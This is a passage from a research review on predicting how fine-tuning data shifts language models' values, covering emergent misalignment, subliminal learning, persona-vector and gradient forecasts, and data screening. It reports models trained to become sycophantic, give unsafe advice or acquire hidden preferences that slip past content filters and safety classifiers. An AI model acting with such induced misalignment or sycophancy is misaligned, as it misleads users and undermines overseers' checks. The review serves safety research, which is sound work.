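For the first two, a language model searches the dataset and writes a report on any harmful patterns, and a second step turns the report into scores. A logistic regression then adds a constant to a weighted sum of the four numbers to get a total *s*, and converts it into a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−s)). The researchers set the weights using the weaker models' results. This forecaster reached an AUROC of 0.801 and was right 69.7% of the time on the balanced test. It also beat a majority vote among twelve weaker models that had been trained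 on the same data.

The forecaster's probabilities are also more accurate. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0, so lower is better. The forecaster scored 0.134, while answering 22% to every question would score about 0.17. GPT-5.6 Sol, given the same four numbers in its prompt, ranked the cases almost as well (0.785) but had a Brier score of 0.206, worse than answering 22% every time.

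In practice the regression relies almost entirely on the second number, the general push towards bad behaviour. This works for emergent misalignment, where many kinds of misconduct increase together. It seems much less suited to a well-meant fix, which may improve one behaviour and damage another. The benchmark doesn't test this, because none of its 32 datasets is an attempt to correct a fault and its questions cover only increases in misconduct. Ten of the datasets demonstrate a particular kind of misconduct, six contain harmless questions and answers, and sixteen are real training collections, most with bad examples mixed in.

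Chen and colleagues also used the forecasts to clean data. They took 1,000 conversations from UltraChat, a public training collection, and removed the ones their system flagged. All 1,000 had passed OpenAI's content filter. On the multiple-choice questions, four models picked up less misconduct from the cleaned data than from the full set, but the results were mixed when compared with deleting the same number of conversations at random. In longer simulated conversations with GPT-4.1, a score for worrying behaviour rose by 0.09 after training on the cleaned data and by 0.13 after training on the full set. The error bars overlap, so the cleaning may have made no difference there.

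### Asking the model about itself

In the test by Chen and colleagues, models that forecast their own behaviour had an AUROC of 0.448, slightly worse than guessing. These models were weaker than the ones that forecast from outside, so they may be bad at forecasting in general rather than especially bad at predicting their own behaviour. A model might still be better than an outside reader at predicting how its own parameters will respond to training.

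One can also put the training examples into the model's prompt instead of making a forecast, then ask a question on another subject and see how the model behaves. This is *in-context learning*. It is often a good approximation of fine-tuning when the new question resembles the examples, but a poor one when the question comes from a different field, which is where side effects appear. For example, researchers found emergent misalignment after training on the examples but not after placing them in the prompt.

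Examples in a prompt don't change the model's parameters, so the model keeps its earlier habits and treats the examples as one more text to respond to. It can continue their pattern on the same subject and return to its usual behavior on another. Fine-tuning changes the parameters, so its effects can reach conversations where the examples never appear. Suppose the examples give reckless career advice and the next question is how much to invest. A model that has only seen them in its prompt may decline to give unethical advice, while a model trained on them may recommend putting everything into shares.

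Researchers have tried to close this gap by training a model to predict its own generalization. They collected slightly harmful advice in 100 fields, such as careers and finance. They trained a copy of the model on advice from one field and recorded its answers to questions from another. Then they put examples from the first field into the original model's prompt and trained it to give the copy's answers to the same questions. They did this for 2,500 pairs of fields and tested the trained model on pairs left out of its training.

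The method predicted how harmful the answers would be more accurately than prompting alone or simpler statistical baselines when the model had 4 billion parameters, but not when it had half a billion. It also worked for everyday opinions and habits. For instance, a model trained to give "artist" as its dream job tends to give creative activities as its way of handling stress.

A person could have guessed most of these results, so they don't show that the method can foresee surprising ones. The researchers tried to produce surprising generalization to test the method on, but failed with models of up to 14 billion parameters.

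In the test closest to a hard case, the researchers trained a model to use old German place names, such as Danzig for Gdańsk, and then asked it which country suffers most from aggression and which is too aggressive. It answered Poland and Germany, respectively. The original model, with the examples only in its prompt, answered Ukraine and Russia. The model trained to predict itself answered Belgium and Montenegro, so it correctly predicted that the answers would change but not what they would change to.

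The collection by Ye and colleagues could supply the missing hard cases, since its effects appear in models of this size, and they propose using it to train forecasters.

### Whether small datasets tell us anything about real training

All these tests use small datasets, and most of the data is artificial. Ye and colleagues train on about 150 examples and Chen and colleagues on 1,000, and both groups use only supervised fine-tuning. A company's training combines far more data from many sources and usually adds preference training and reinforcement learning. According to *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026), Minder and colleagues argue that training on narrow data is an unrealistic stand-in for full training, and they recommend mixing in harmless data.

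Small datasets can also give misleading results because of superficial features. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), researchers made models misbehave by training them on narrow bad data, then found that a few good examples seemed to correct them almost at once. This was largely due to a difference in answer length. When the researchers made the lengths similar and kept the meaning, the models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery. Someone reading the data for its moral content would easily overlook this difference.

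The objection is weaker for value interventions than for training as a whole, because many value interventions are small. Ibrahim and colleagues made models warmer and less accurate with 1,617 conversations. A developer may also mix a fix into a larger training run. Chen and colleagues partly cover this case by adding bad examples to real datasets until they made up 10%, 25% or 50% of the data. Their forecaster's Brier score barely changed as the share of sycophantic examples in UltraChat grew.

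How the researchers chose their data matters more. Ye and colleagues searched for datasets whose effects are hard to spot by reading them, so their study probably understates how useful reading is for an ordinary fix. Chen and colleagues mostly use data that somebody deliberately made bad, which a reader can often recognise as bad, so their results may overstate how useful reading is for a fix whose every example looks good.

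*Where Do LLM Values Come From* tests forecasts on real training data from Olmo 3, a 7-billion-parameter model whose developers published the data for every training stage. The researchers measured how the model ranked 265 values after each stage. Values linked to safety rose during supervised fine-tuning, which included examples written for that purpose. They fell again during preference training, although Olmo's developers had curated that data too.

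The researchers then tried to predict such changes from the training data, in Olmo and several other models. The predicted and actual changes were generally positively correlated, but the researchers call the results somewhat inconclusive. Many values rise and fall with the model's general willingness to refuse, so a method that detects only a change in that willingness can appear to predict changes in dozens of values. A random 1% of the data gave much the same predictions as all of it, which suggests that reading a sample may be enough.

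One of their methods used only the text, comparing the meaning of the training examples with that of answers that express each value. It failed to predict that training on buggy code would weaken some safety-related values, because the coding requests looked harmless. A method that used the model's activations predicted these changes moderately well. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging*, which also uses a model's internals, aims to predict which behaviours a preference dataset will strengthen or suppress.

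## Predicting how training on one value moves others

Activations forecast the effects of buggy code better than text does, which fits the idea that training on one value should move another if the model represents the two in similar ways. The idea has some mathematical basis, and Liu and colleagues tested it on 66 values in October 2026.

### Why similar values might move together

A model with parameters θ shows the value being trained to a degree T(θ) and some untargeted behaviour to a degree U(θ). Each could be the average log probability the model assigns to a set of answers that show that value or behaviour, which changes smoothly with the parameters. The gradient of T, written g_T, lists, for each parameter, the rate at which T changes as that parameter increases. The gradient of U is written g_U.

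A training step moves each parameter in proportion to its entry in g_T:

θ_new = θ + η g_T

Here η is the learning rate, a small number that sets the length of the step. If the step is short, the change in U is close to a sum over all parameters of how far each one moved times how fast U changes with it. That sum is an inner product, so

U(θ_new) − U(θ) ≈ η (g_U · g_T)

Suppose a model has only two parameters and a learning rate of 0.01, and the gradient for honesty is (3, 1), for tact (1, −2) and for keeping confidences (−1, 1). One step of honesty training changes tact by about 0.01 × (3 × 1 + 1 × (−2)) = +0.01 and keeping confidences by about 0.01 × (3 × (−1) + 1 × 1) = −0.02. The sign of the inner product gives the direction of the side effect. The cosine similarity between the two gradients has the same sign, because the inner product is the cosine multiplied by the gradients' lengths.

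Many of a model's parameters sit in matrices that turn incoming activations, x, into outgoing ones. For such a matrix, the gradient combines x with d, the direction in which the outgoing activations would have to move to raise the behaviour fastest. The inner product of the gradients for two texts then works out as

(x₁ · x₂) × (d₁ · d₂)

So training on one text has a large effect on another when the model represents the two texts similarly and both behaviours require a similar change. A persona vector is roughly an estimate of d, so comparing persona vectors leaves out x, which reflects how similarly the model represents the training and test prompts. It also leaves out how shared parameters link different positions in a text. *Shifting the Gradient* (2026) derives how these links affect the actual change in activations after a training step.

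The approximation is reasonable only for short steps because it drops terms that grow with the square of the learning rate, as *Reciprocity in Machine Learning* (Sundararajan and Krichene, 2022) points out. A training run also has many steps, and the gradients change along the way. Liu and colleagues' preference training, for example, takes 250 steps per value. *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (2020) deals with this by adding up the inner products along the path of training, which can explain a finished run but can't forecast a new one. A forecast made from the starting model works only if the inner products keep roughly the same relative sizes throughout training. *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) cites evidence from Ren and Sutherland that they do during language model fine-tuning.

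The derivation also assumes plain gradient steps, but Liu and colleagues train with AdamW, which rescales the step for each parameter. In addition, a small change in log probability may not change any of the model's answers. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether similar values move together.

### How the generalization matrix is built

Anthropic's constitution describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave. Liu and colleagues started from an existing list of 211 values in it. They kept those that a judge could recognise in a single exchange and for which a model would write examples of the opposite, then removed near-duplicates, which left 66. These include giving honest feedback on creative work, keeping quiet about personal political opinions, avoiding a preachy tone and offering practical advice to people who intend to take risks anyway. The filter removed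 values about extreme dangers, because models refused to write examples that violated them. The results therefore provide little evidence about the values whose loss would be worst.

The researchers trained four base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, two from the Olmo 3 family and two from Qwen 3. For supervised fine-tuning, they used 5,000 generated examples for each of the 66 values. For preference training, they took pairs of answers from six public collections and had a language model mark which answer in each pair better followed each value. They assigned each pair to at most one value. Only 49 values had at least 4,000 pairs, so the main comparison covers training on those 49. Before preference training, they taught each base model to follow instructions, using about 20,000 examples that involved none of the 66 values.

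To test the trained models, they generated scenarios in which two values recommend different actions. In one, a gardener wants a plain yes or no on whether to prune the roses before a frost, and has no time to check with local experts. A confident answer gives the gardener what they asked for but hides how uncertain the advice is. After quality checks, they had 11,188 scenarios, or about 340 for each value. A language model scored how far each answer supported the value in question, and averaging these scores over a value's scenarios gives a number between 0 and 1.

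Let *a* be this number before training on value A, and *a′* the number afterwards, both measured on value B. The entry for A and B in the generalization matrix is

- G(A, B) = (a′ − a)/(1 − a) if the number rises or stays the same
- G(A, B) = (a′ − a)/a if it falls.

The table has 49 rows for the trained values and 66 columns for the tested values. All but 49 of its 3,234 entries are side effects. *Value Alignment Tax* (Chen and Shen, 2026) had earlier scaled side effects differently, relative to how much the training improved its target.

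The side effects were large. In the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model after preference training, the average G was 0.33 on the trained value, and the average size of the change on the other values was 0.18. On the plain 0-to-1 scale, these are changes of 0.17 and 0.10. Sampling error from the choice of scenarios is much smaller than these changes. The largest fall in the matrix was −0.79, so training on one value removed most of the model's support for another.

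Each scenario in the test forces a choice between two values, so a model that moves towards one moves away from the other. The matrix therefore shows changes in priorities, and a model with a lower score for tact may be just as tactful when no other value competes with it. The scores also include any general effects of fine-tuning, because they compare each trained model only with its starting point, not with a control model trained on unrelated data.

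The same model, Qwen-3.6-27B, generated the supervised training answers, labelled the preference pairs, wrote the scenarios and scored the results. If it associates two values more closely than people do, that association could affect the matrix at any of these steps.

### Five ways to represent a value

Liu and colleagues then tried to predict the matrix without using any of the trained models. They turned each value into a list of numbers in five ways:

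- *Description embeddings.* A separate model that represents the meaning of sentences converts the value's written definition into a vector.
- *Behaviour embeddings.* The same model converts answers that support the value and answers that oppose it, and the researchers take the average difference.
- *Weight differences.* They fine-tune one copy of the base model on the supporting answers and another on the opposing ones, then subtract the parameters of one from those of the other.
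- *Persona vectors.* They build one per value from the base model's activations on the same answers.
- *Gradients.* They compute the direction in which preference training on these answers would push the activations, averaged over all pairs. This comes closest to the derivation above, although it uses gradients with respect to activations instead of parameters.

To build a persona vector, researchers write system prompts (standing instructions) that tell the model to show a trait or its opposite. They ask the model the same questions under both kinds of prompt and discard answers that don't follow the instruction. For each remaining answer, they record the activations at one layer and average them over its words. Then they subtract the average for the opposite group from the average for the trait group. Because the questions are the same for both groups, much of what relates only to their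 subject cancels out, and the difference reflects how the model answered. If the activations averaged (5, 2) for answers showing the trait and (4, 4) for the others, the vector would be (1, −2).

To choose a layer, Liu and colleagues added the vector from each candidate layer to the running model and kept the layer where it increased the trait most. The choice mattered little, since nearly all the layers they tried gave almost the same ranking of the pairs of values.

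The recipe fails if the model won't produce both kinds of answer. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, tried to build an "evil" vector for gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, but it refused to write the evil answers, so they had to take the vector from a fine-tuned variant. The contrast can also be too weak to use. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) built vectors for 240 traits, keeping a trait only if enough of its contrasting answers differed by at least 50 points on a 100-point scale.

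### How well similarity predicts side effects

For every pair of different values, Liu and colleagues computed the cosine similarity between the two representations and compared it with G. They measured the agreement by *rank correlation* (Spearman's ρ), which compares the order of two lists and ignores the distances between entries. With *n* items, no ties, and a difference of *d* between an item's two ranks, it is

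ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²)/(n(n² − 1))

If one order is the reverse of the other, ρ is −1. Here is an invented case with five values after training on honesty:

| Tested value | Similarity to honesty | Rank | G | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admitting uncertainty | 0.62 | 1 | 0.05 | 3 |
| Criticising frankly | 0.48 | 2 | 0.12 | 2 |
| Correcting bad advice | 0.31 | 3 | 0.20 | 1 |
| Being tactful | 0.10 | 4 | −0.15 | 5 |
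| Keeping confidences | −0.05 | 5 | −0.08 | 4 |

The squared differences add up to 10, so ρ = 1 − 60/120 = 0.5.

The best activation-based representations averaged 0.45 across the four models and two training methods. Description embeddings reached 0.05, which is almost no relation. Behaviour embeddings from the same sentence model did much better than description embeddings, but worse than the best activation-based representations.

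The list of values suggests why their descriptions fail to predict how training on one value moves others. Offering practical advice to people who take risks and declining to enable self-destructive habits have similar subjects, but the first pushes the model to help and the second pushes it to hold back. Avoiding padding and not suspecting malicious intent have dissimilar descriptions, but both favour a direct answer.

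Liu and colleagues also forecast from the actual training data, the preference pairs, instead of generic examples of a value. Forecasts made with persona vectors improved only slightly, by an amount that could be chance, and those made with gradients got significantly worse. The researchers suspect that the generic examples show a sharper contrast between following a value and opposing it.

A correlation of 0.45 is useful for deciding what to test first. If similarities and scores followed a joint normal distribution, which is only a rough assumption, the more similar of two randomly chosen pairs of values would have the higher G about 65% of the time. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, and description embeddings about 52%. On the same assumption, a developer who checked the least similar tenth of all pairs would find about 30% of the worst tenth of the falls, three times as many as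 in a random tenth.

Skipping tests on this basis would be much riskier. A developer who checked only the less similar half would miss nearly a fifth of the worst falls. The correlation also pools all 49 trained values, but a developer making one fix needs the side effects of that fix ranked correctly, and the ranking may be more or less accurate for that fix than it is overall.

The rank correlation also doesn't show how often the method correctly predicts whether a value will rise or fall. In the invented table, tact has a positive similarity to honesty but falls after training. Subtracting 0.3 from every G would make all five values fall without changing the rank correlation of 0.5. *Where Do LLM Values Come From* warns against interpreting the sign of such a measure on its own, because value vectors can share a large component that many datasets push in the same direction. Its forecasts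 only rank the values by how they will change relative to one another.

In that study, values also differed mainly along two dimensions, safe versus unsafe and emotional versus logical. Many of the 66 constitutional values are about helping more readily or being more careful, so one dimension of caution might account for much of the 0.45. To check this, it would help to compare the result with a forecast based only on how strongly each value favours caution.

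### One-way effects

Because cosine similarity is symmetric, it can't represent one-way effects. To estimate how much this limits prediction, Liu and colleagues made their matrix symmetric and correlated the result with the original. The average correlation was 0.89, which they treat as a ceiling for any symmetric method.

The 0.89 correlation between the matrix and its symmetric version makes the matrix look more symmetric than it is. If the symmetric version averages each entry with its mirror image, half of every entry comes from the original, so the two would correlate at about 0.71 even if the effects in opposite directions were unrelated. If those effects correlate at *r* and vary equally, the two matrices correlate at √((1 + r)/2), so 0.89 implies an *r* of roughly 0.58. The effect of honesty training on tact is therefore a fair guide to the effect of tact training on honesty, but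 there could be many exceptions.

Research on skills has found that training on one skill can affect a second differently from how training on the second affects the first. Siboni and Rostami (2026), in *A helps B while B hurts A*, trained models on mixtures of eight kinds of exercise generated from the same neuroscience papers. In a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, replacing an average exercise type with definitions raised accuracy on questions that require several steps of reasoning by 5.3 percentage points. Adding those questions to the mixture lowered accuracy on definitions by 1.9 points. Of 28 pairs of exercise types, 14 had reliably different effects in the two directions, and in three pairs the effects had opposite signs. The correlation between effects in opposite directions was only 0.30. This figure may differ for values, but a symmetric score could not have represented any of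 these differences.

One-way effects are consistent with the derivation. Sundararajan and Krichene note that g_U · g_T is the same whichever behaviour comes first, but this symmetry applies only to a single step, and only when the same function serves as both the training goal and the test. Liu and colleagues' experiments don't meet the second condition, because they train on conversations and test on conflict scenarios. After the first step, honesty training and tact training also leave the model with different weights, where the gradients are different.

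The score G can be asymmetric even when training on each of two values raises the other by the same amount. If honesty training raises tact from 0.40 to 0.45, G is 0.05/0.60 = 0.08. If tact training raises honesty from 0.90 to 0.95, G is 0.05/0.10 = 0.5.

A forecast can be directional if it represents the training data and the tested value differently. *Where Do LLM Values Come From* measured how far a dataset's average update points along each value's vector, so swapping the trained and tested values can change the forecast. Including how easily each tested behaviour moves can also make a forecast directional. *Donors and Recipients* (2025) found that transfer between tasks and between languages depended mainly on how receptive the target was. The forecaster by Chen and colleagues already includes a similar measure, how often a type of misconduct increased in earlier training runs.

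### Forecasting from other models

The best predictor of one model's matrix was another model's matrix. Liu and colleagues found an average rank correlation of 0.76 between matrices across all combinations of model and training method. When two models were trained by the same method, their matrices had correlations of 0.87 to 0.94, twice the best correlation achieved using representations. Matrices from different methods had correlations of 0.58 to 0.69, even when they came from the same model.

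This agrees with Ye and colleagues' conclusion that side effects come largely from the data. But the two methods used different data, so the experiment can't show whether the data or the method caused the drop. Some of the agreement may also come from effects that almost any fine-tuning has, or from the shared judge.

A developer could therefore try a fix on a small model before applying it to a large one. After preference training, the 7-billion-parameter Olmo model's matrix correlated at 0.93 with that of the 32-billion-parameter version. However, all four base models are fairly small, and none had been through a company's full safety training. *may research note* reports less encouraging results from an earlier pilot study with nine values. Training a different model predicted the effects with a correlation of about 0.63, compared with 0.32 for persona vectors. Even repeating the experiment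 with a different split of the same data gave a correlation of only about 0.8. The pilot's estimates are much rougher because it had only 72 pairs of different values.

Siboni and Rostami show how trial runs can be used to predict the effects of untried combinations of exercise types. They fitted one number for the effect of each exercise type on each skill, then recorded predictions for new mixtures before training on them. The errors were less than half as large as those of a forecast that ignored the mixture. For the 32-billion-parameter model, predictions based on 24 randomly chosen runs were almost as good as those based on the full set. A developer could do the same with fixes for different values, but would first have to train on each fix several times.

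Predictions of how far one trait will spread are also better. In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) trained five models to give unsafe advice in one field and measured how often they gave it in others. The rate in one field rose with the rate in another along nearly the same straight line for most models and training settings, after a transformation that stretches out rates near 0% and 100%. When they left one model out and predicted its rates from the others, the line explained a median of 67% of the variation for unsafe advice and 94% for sycophancy.

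This method requires measuring how often the trained model shows the behaviour in the original field, so it can replace some tests after training but can't warn a developer beforehand. It also revealed a possible way to limit the spread, which is to train only the last three layers. Once the model had learned the behaviour well, this produced less unsafe advice in other fields for the same amount in the original field. It did not reduce the spread of sycophancy.

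Side effects may carry over between models partly because models arrange values in similar ways. Liu and colleagues compared the tables of persona-vector similarities from different models and found an average rank correlation of 0.84. They then built vectors for 266 values that researchers had found in real conversations with Claude, and sorted them into four groups: attunement to people's feelings, rigour, stewardship of society's long-term welfare, and integrity.

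Training on values in the same group tended to produce similar side effects, more so than training on values grouped by two earlier classifications. But the boundaries between groups are not firm. When the researchers repeated the sorting with a smaller Qwen model, the agreement between the two sets of groups was 0.24, where 1 means identical groups and 0 means no more agreement than chance. The two models' results match much better on which values are close together than on where to divide them.

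### Training on several values at once

Developers usually train a model on a list of values. Liu and colleagues defined the *coherence* of such a list as the average cosine similarity between all pairs of its values, and expected a model's values to be more stable after training on a more coherent list. They drew 64 lists of six values each, ranging from low to high coherence, and trained a separate copy of the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on each list.

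To test a copy, the researchers inserted an answer that violated its values into the conversation as if the model had given it, then had the user ask for more. In the gardening scenario, the inserted answer confidently recommends light pruning and says there is no need to consult local experts. A robust model returns to its trained values instead of continuing to violate them. The researchers measured robustness by how often answers that had followed the target values still did so after the insertion.

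Coherence based on persona vectors had a rank correlation of 0.43 with robustness, which would be very unlikely by chance. With description embeddings, the correlation was 0.12 and could easily have arisen by chance. Persona-vector coherence also correlated with two other measures of robustness, at 0.58 and 0.62.

The researchers chose equal numbers of lists from each part of the coherence range. This makes a relation easier to detect, but probably makes the correlation higher than it would be for randomly chosen lists. Repetition, rather than harmony between values, could also explain the result. Each model was trained on 12,000 examples, 2,000 per value. If the six values are nearly the same, all 12,000 examples teach much the same behaviour, and the model may retain it simply because it was trained on it more.

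The coherence measure is more useful for checking an existing list of values than for choosing one, because a developer who chose values only for their coherence would end up with near-synonyms. It can identify values that fit poorly with the rest, so that the developer can add training examples for them or test them more thoroughly.

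## Screening datasets and steering vectors for side effects

The generalization matrix describes values in general, but a developer usually plans to change a model with one particular dataset or steering vector. Running that dataset or vector through the unmodified model produces activations that may reveal its side effects before the developer trains or steers the model.

### Comparing training answers with the model's own

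One way to screen a dataset is to measure how far its answers point along a persona vector. The calculation has four steps:

1. Run the unmodified model over a training prompt and its answer, and average the activations at one layer over the words of the answer.
2. Scale the persona vector to length 1 and take its inner product with this average. The result is the *projection*, the distance the activations extend in the vector's direction.
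3. Do the same with the answer that the unmodified model itself writes to the prompt.
4. Subtract the second projection from the first, and average over the dataset. This is the *projection difference*.

Suppose the vector for sycophancy is (0.6, 0.8). If the activations average (3, 2) for a training answer and (2, 1) for the model's own answer, the projections are 3.4 and 2.0, and the difference is 1.4. A positive average difference across the dataset suggests that training will make the model more sycophantic.

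Comparing the training answers with the model's own answers to the same prompts removes much of the prompts' effect. Without this comparison, prompts from users seeking praise might give a high projection on sycophancy whatever the answers were like. The comparison also has a mathematical basis, because if a model trains on answers sampled from its own probabilities, the gradients cancel out on average and the first step has no expected effect. The model changes because the training answers differ from the ones it would have written anyway.

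*Knowingly Wrong* (Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea of screening data with persona vectors to *Persona Vectors* (Runjin Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025). That work found a strong correlation between how far fine-tuning had moved a model along a vector and how strongly the model then showed the trait. Measuring that movement requires the trained model, so projecting the data onto the vector serves as a substitute that is available before training.

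### Where the projections succeed and fail

Villegas-Suarez and colleagues tested the substitute on data that is false but harmless to read. They collected wrong answers to questions about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports, sorted them into five levels of wrongness, and fine-tuned the 27-billion-parameter model Qwen3.6 on each level. With the mathematics answers, the share of misaligned answers to unrelated questions rose from 4% at the mildest level to over 60% at the worst. When they ran the datasets through the unmodified model, the projections on dishonesty, overconfidence and machiavellianism also rose with the level of wrongness.

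Misalignment also correlated with a simpler measurement, the probability that the unmodified model gave to the training answers when it could choose the correct ones instead. The lower this probability was, the more misaligned the model became after training. The correlation was above 0.8 in every subject on one set of test questions and above 0.7 on another. These correlations are not very precise because each subject had so few levels.

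In a more realistic experiment, they taught the model false versions of twelve recent news events, one at a time. For each event, they generated one set of training data by telling a model to assert the false version and never admit that it was false, and another by giving a model a detailed account of a world where that version was true. They removed these instructions before training. The first set caused more misalignment for eleven of the twelve events.

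Screening the false datasets for harmful content gave almost no warning. The safety classifier Llama Guard flagged at most 2.2% of the examples in any false dataset, and GPT-4o, used as a judge of harm, flagged at most 1.2%. Both flagged at least 76% of the examples in datasets of openly bad medical or financial advice. Both kinds of false data had higher projections on the persona vectors for hallucination, dishonesty and manipulativeness than matching data about the true event. But the two kinds had similar projections, so the vectors could be used to detect the falsehood but not to tell which dataset would do more damage.

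The projection difference might have done better or worse if this comparison had used the model's own answers as its baseline instead of matched true data. Developers will also rarely have a true version of their dataset.

### Adding the data to the running model

A projection gives a number for one trait. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, instead used a dataset's activations to change the model's behavior. They recorded the activations at the last position of each training example and averaged them over the dataset. They then added a multiple of this average to the unmodified model's activations while it answered test questions, and used its answers as the forecast.

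They tried this on *subliminal learning*, in which data passes on a preference without mentioning it. For example, a model trained on text from another model that likes pandas may come to like pandas too, even after human and machine checks have removed every visible reference to them. The table shows how often the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model named each favourite, in percent.

| Favourite in the training data | Before training | Forecast | After training |
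|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4 | 25.8 | 30.0 |
| The UK | 5.4 | 13.0 | 11.2 |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4 | 22.0 | 98.4 |
| New York City | 75.8 | 83.0 | 3.4 |

Neither searching the data for keywords nor asking GPT-4o to read it detected any of these preferences. Forecasts from the activations had the right direction in three of four cases, although the one for Reagan was far too low.

Whether New York counts as a failure depends on the baseline. Training on ordinary data without the hidden preference lowered the rate even further, to 0.8%, so the New York data did raise the preference slightly relative to that control. Fine-tuning in general caused the sharp drop, which the average of the dataset's activations did not show.

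The forecasts also depend on how strongly the researchers add the average. They tried a range of strengths and reported the best result, but a developer who doesn't know the outcome would have to choose the strength in advance. That choice can even affect whether the forecast is a rise or a fall. With one harmless dataset of instructions, adding the average raised the model's rate of unsafe answers from 40.8% to 47.3%, and subtracting it at the same strength raised the rate to 48.0%. After actual training on the dataset, the rate was 41.9%. So part of the forecast rise may come from disturbing the model rather than from anything specific to the data.

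Forecasting took about 450 seconds of computing on the 14-billion-parameter model, compared with 1,700 to 2,500 seconds for training it. This saving is modest for small datasets, where a developer could train the model and test it instead. It would matter more for large datasets, since a few examples seem to be enough for a forecast. With only four examples from the Reagan data, the forecast was 15.6%, which was in the right direction.

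### Finding features without naming them first

Persona vectors require someone to name a trait. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) finds its own categories. It is a small network that rewrites a model's activations as a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and then rebuilds the activations from that list. In one common version, it turns the activations *z* into

h = TopK(W_e z − b)

where TopK keeps the K largest numbers and sets the rest to zero. It then rebuilds the activations as

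ẑ = W_d h + b

Training adjusts the matrices W_e and W_d and the list *b* to minimise the squared distance between ẑ and *z*. Each entry in *h* is called a *feature*. Because only a few features can be active at once, each one tends to respond to a single recognisable concept, such as a mathematical definition or a style of apology. People or language models label the features by looking at the texts that activate them.

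Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, used these features to analyze Dolci, the public training data behind the Olmo 3 models. For groups of related features, they measured how much more often the features were active in the chosen answers of Dolci's preference data than in the rejected ones. A feature might be more common in chosen answers merely because those answers are longer, so they compared the gap within each topic with the gap elsewhere in the data. They kept only gaps that had the same sign in both halves of the data.

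They then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the data with DPO and compared the features of its answers before and after. The forecasts explained 90% of the variation in how the groups of features changed. Forecasts of the changes for particular kinds of prompt explained 58%, probably because many of these made up only about 0.1% of the data.

The 90% figure is weaker evidence about side effects than it sounds, because the researchers measured the changes on prompts from Dolci itself. But some of the findings held up on separate tests. The features showed that the data often rewarded complying with unsafe requests, and models of 7 to 70 billion parameters did refuse fewer harmful requests after training on it. The method also found behaviours that a developer would be unlikely to list, such as agreeing with users' speculative physics and adding links to answers on sensitive subjects.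 Both became more common after training, and nearly all the links the researchers inspected were invented.

The researchers could not always prevent the side effects they knew about. They tried several remedies for four such behaviours, including removing training examples and subtracting a feature's score from the training reward. Only one of the four, inventing links, fell by a statistically significant amount. Removing examples of questionable fan fiction did not stop the model from writing more of it, perhaps because an earlier stage of training had already taught it to.

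### Gradients and single examples

*Teach the Way It Thinks* (2026) combines activations, which show how a model represents an example, with gradients, which show how training on the example would change the model. A small model writes answers to a training prompt, and the researchers project the gradients of those answers onto the directions of SAE features. This gives a profile of the features that training on the prompt would affect. The researchers use these profiles to choose useful training data, but a developer could in principle search them for unwanted features.

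Developers can also use gradients to estimate how much each example contributes to a chosen behaviour, then delete the worst ones. *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (2026) concludes that this does not work reliably when the trait is hidden. Sycophancy can be just as hard to remove. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) describes a method that ranks preference pairs by comparing each one with how training changed the model's activations. Deleting the top 30,000 pairs had removed 63% of a different unwanted behaviour in earlier work, but deleting 60,000 did not reduce sycophancy.

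The likely reason is that many examples each contribute a little. If so, a forecast for a whole dataset could be right even though no single example looks responsible. With no obvious examples to remove, the developer would have to reject the dataset or change the training method.

Side effects also depend on the training method, which limits what any of these screens can predict. *Low-rank adaptation* (LoRA) is a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original parameters fixed and trains small matrices added to them. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) compares it with full fine-tuning on the same code. LoRA moved Qwen2.5 models towards a misaligned persona when the code was insecure. Full fine-tuning moved them slightly away from it whether the code was insecure or not. A projection of the insecure code is the same for both methods, so it would predict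 the wrong direction for one of them.

### Predicting which questions will go wrong

A developer may know that a dataset is risky without knowing which prompts will lead to harmful answers. One model trained on insecure code was asked a question about making a quick buck, and its answers averaged 80 on a scale where 100 is harmless. When the question asked for the answer in a structured data format, the average was 97.

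Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried to predict such differences from how the model represents each question before fine-tuning. They trained two 32-billion-parameter Qwen models on insecure code or risky financial advice and scored 50 or 100 answers to each test question. One test had 1,414 ordinary user questions and another had 320 questions designed to bring out harmful answers. They measured how strongly each question's activations before fine-tuning pointed along 150 random directions, then used these measurements to fit a lasso regression, a form of linear regression that sets many weights to zero.

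On questions not used to fit it, the regression explained 22% to 52% of the variation in harmlessness. Its typical error was 16 to 21 points, compared with 24 to 27 points for always guessing the average score. This is accurate enough to decide which questions to test first, but not to declare any of them safe.

This is only partly a forecast, because the activations come from before training but the regression learns its weights from the trained model's scores on other questions. So it needs a trained model first, as does the straight line that Mukherjee and colleagues found between fields. Weights learned from one dataset might work for another, but this would need testing, because the scores varied with the training data as well as with the question.

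The same experiments suggest why the activations help. If the model represented a test question similarly to the training prompts before training, its representations of both also shifted in similar ways during training. At a middle layer, the overlap before training explained 84% of the variation in how closely a question's shift matched those of the training prompts, while overlap with random directions explained about 3%. At the last layer, the overlap with the training prompts explained only 26%. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) reports the same pattern, and the shifts were much less similar for questions from two unrelated collections.

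This fits the derivation for a single training step, where prompt similarity is the part that persona vectors leave out. A better forecast might use persona vectors to predict what will change and prompt similarity to predict which prompts the change will affect.

### Forecasting the effects of steering

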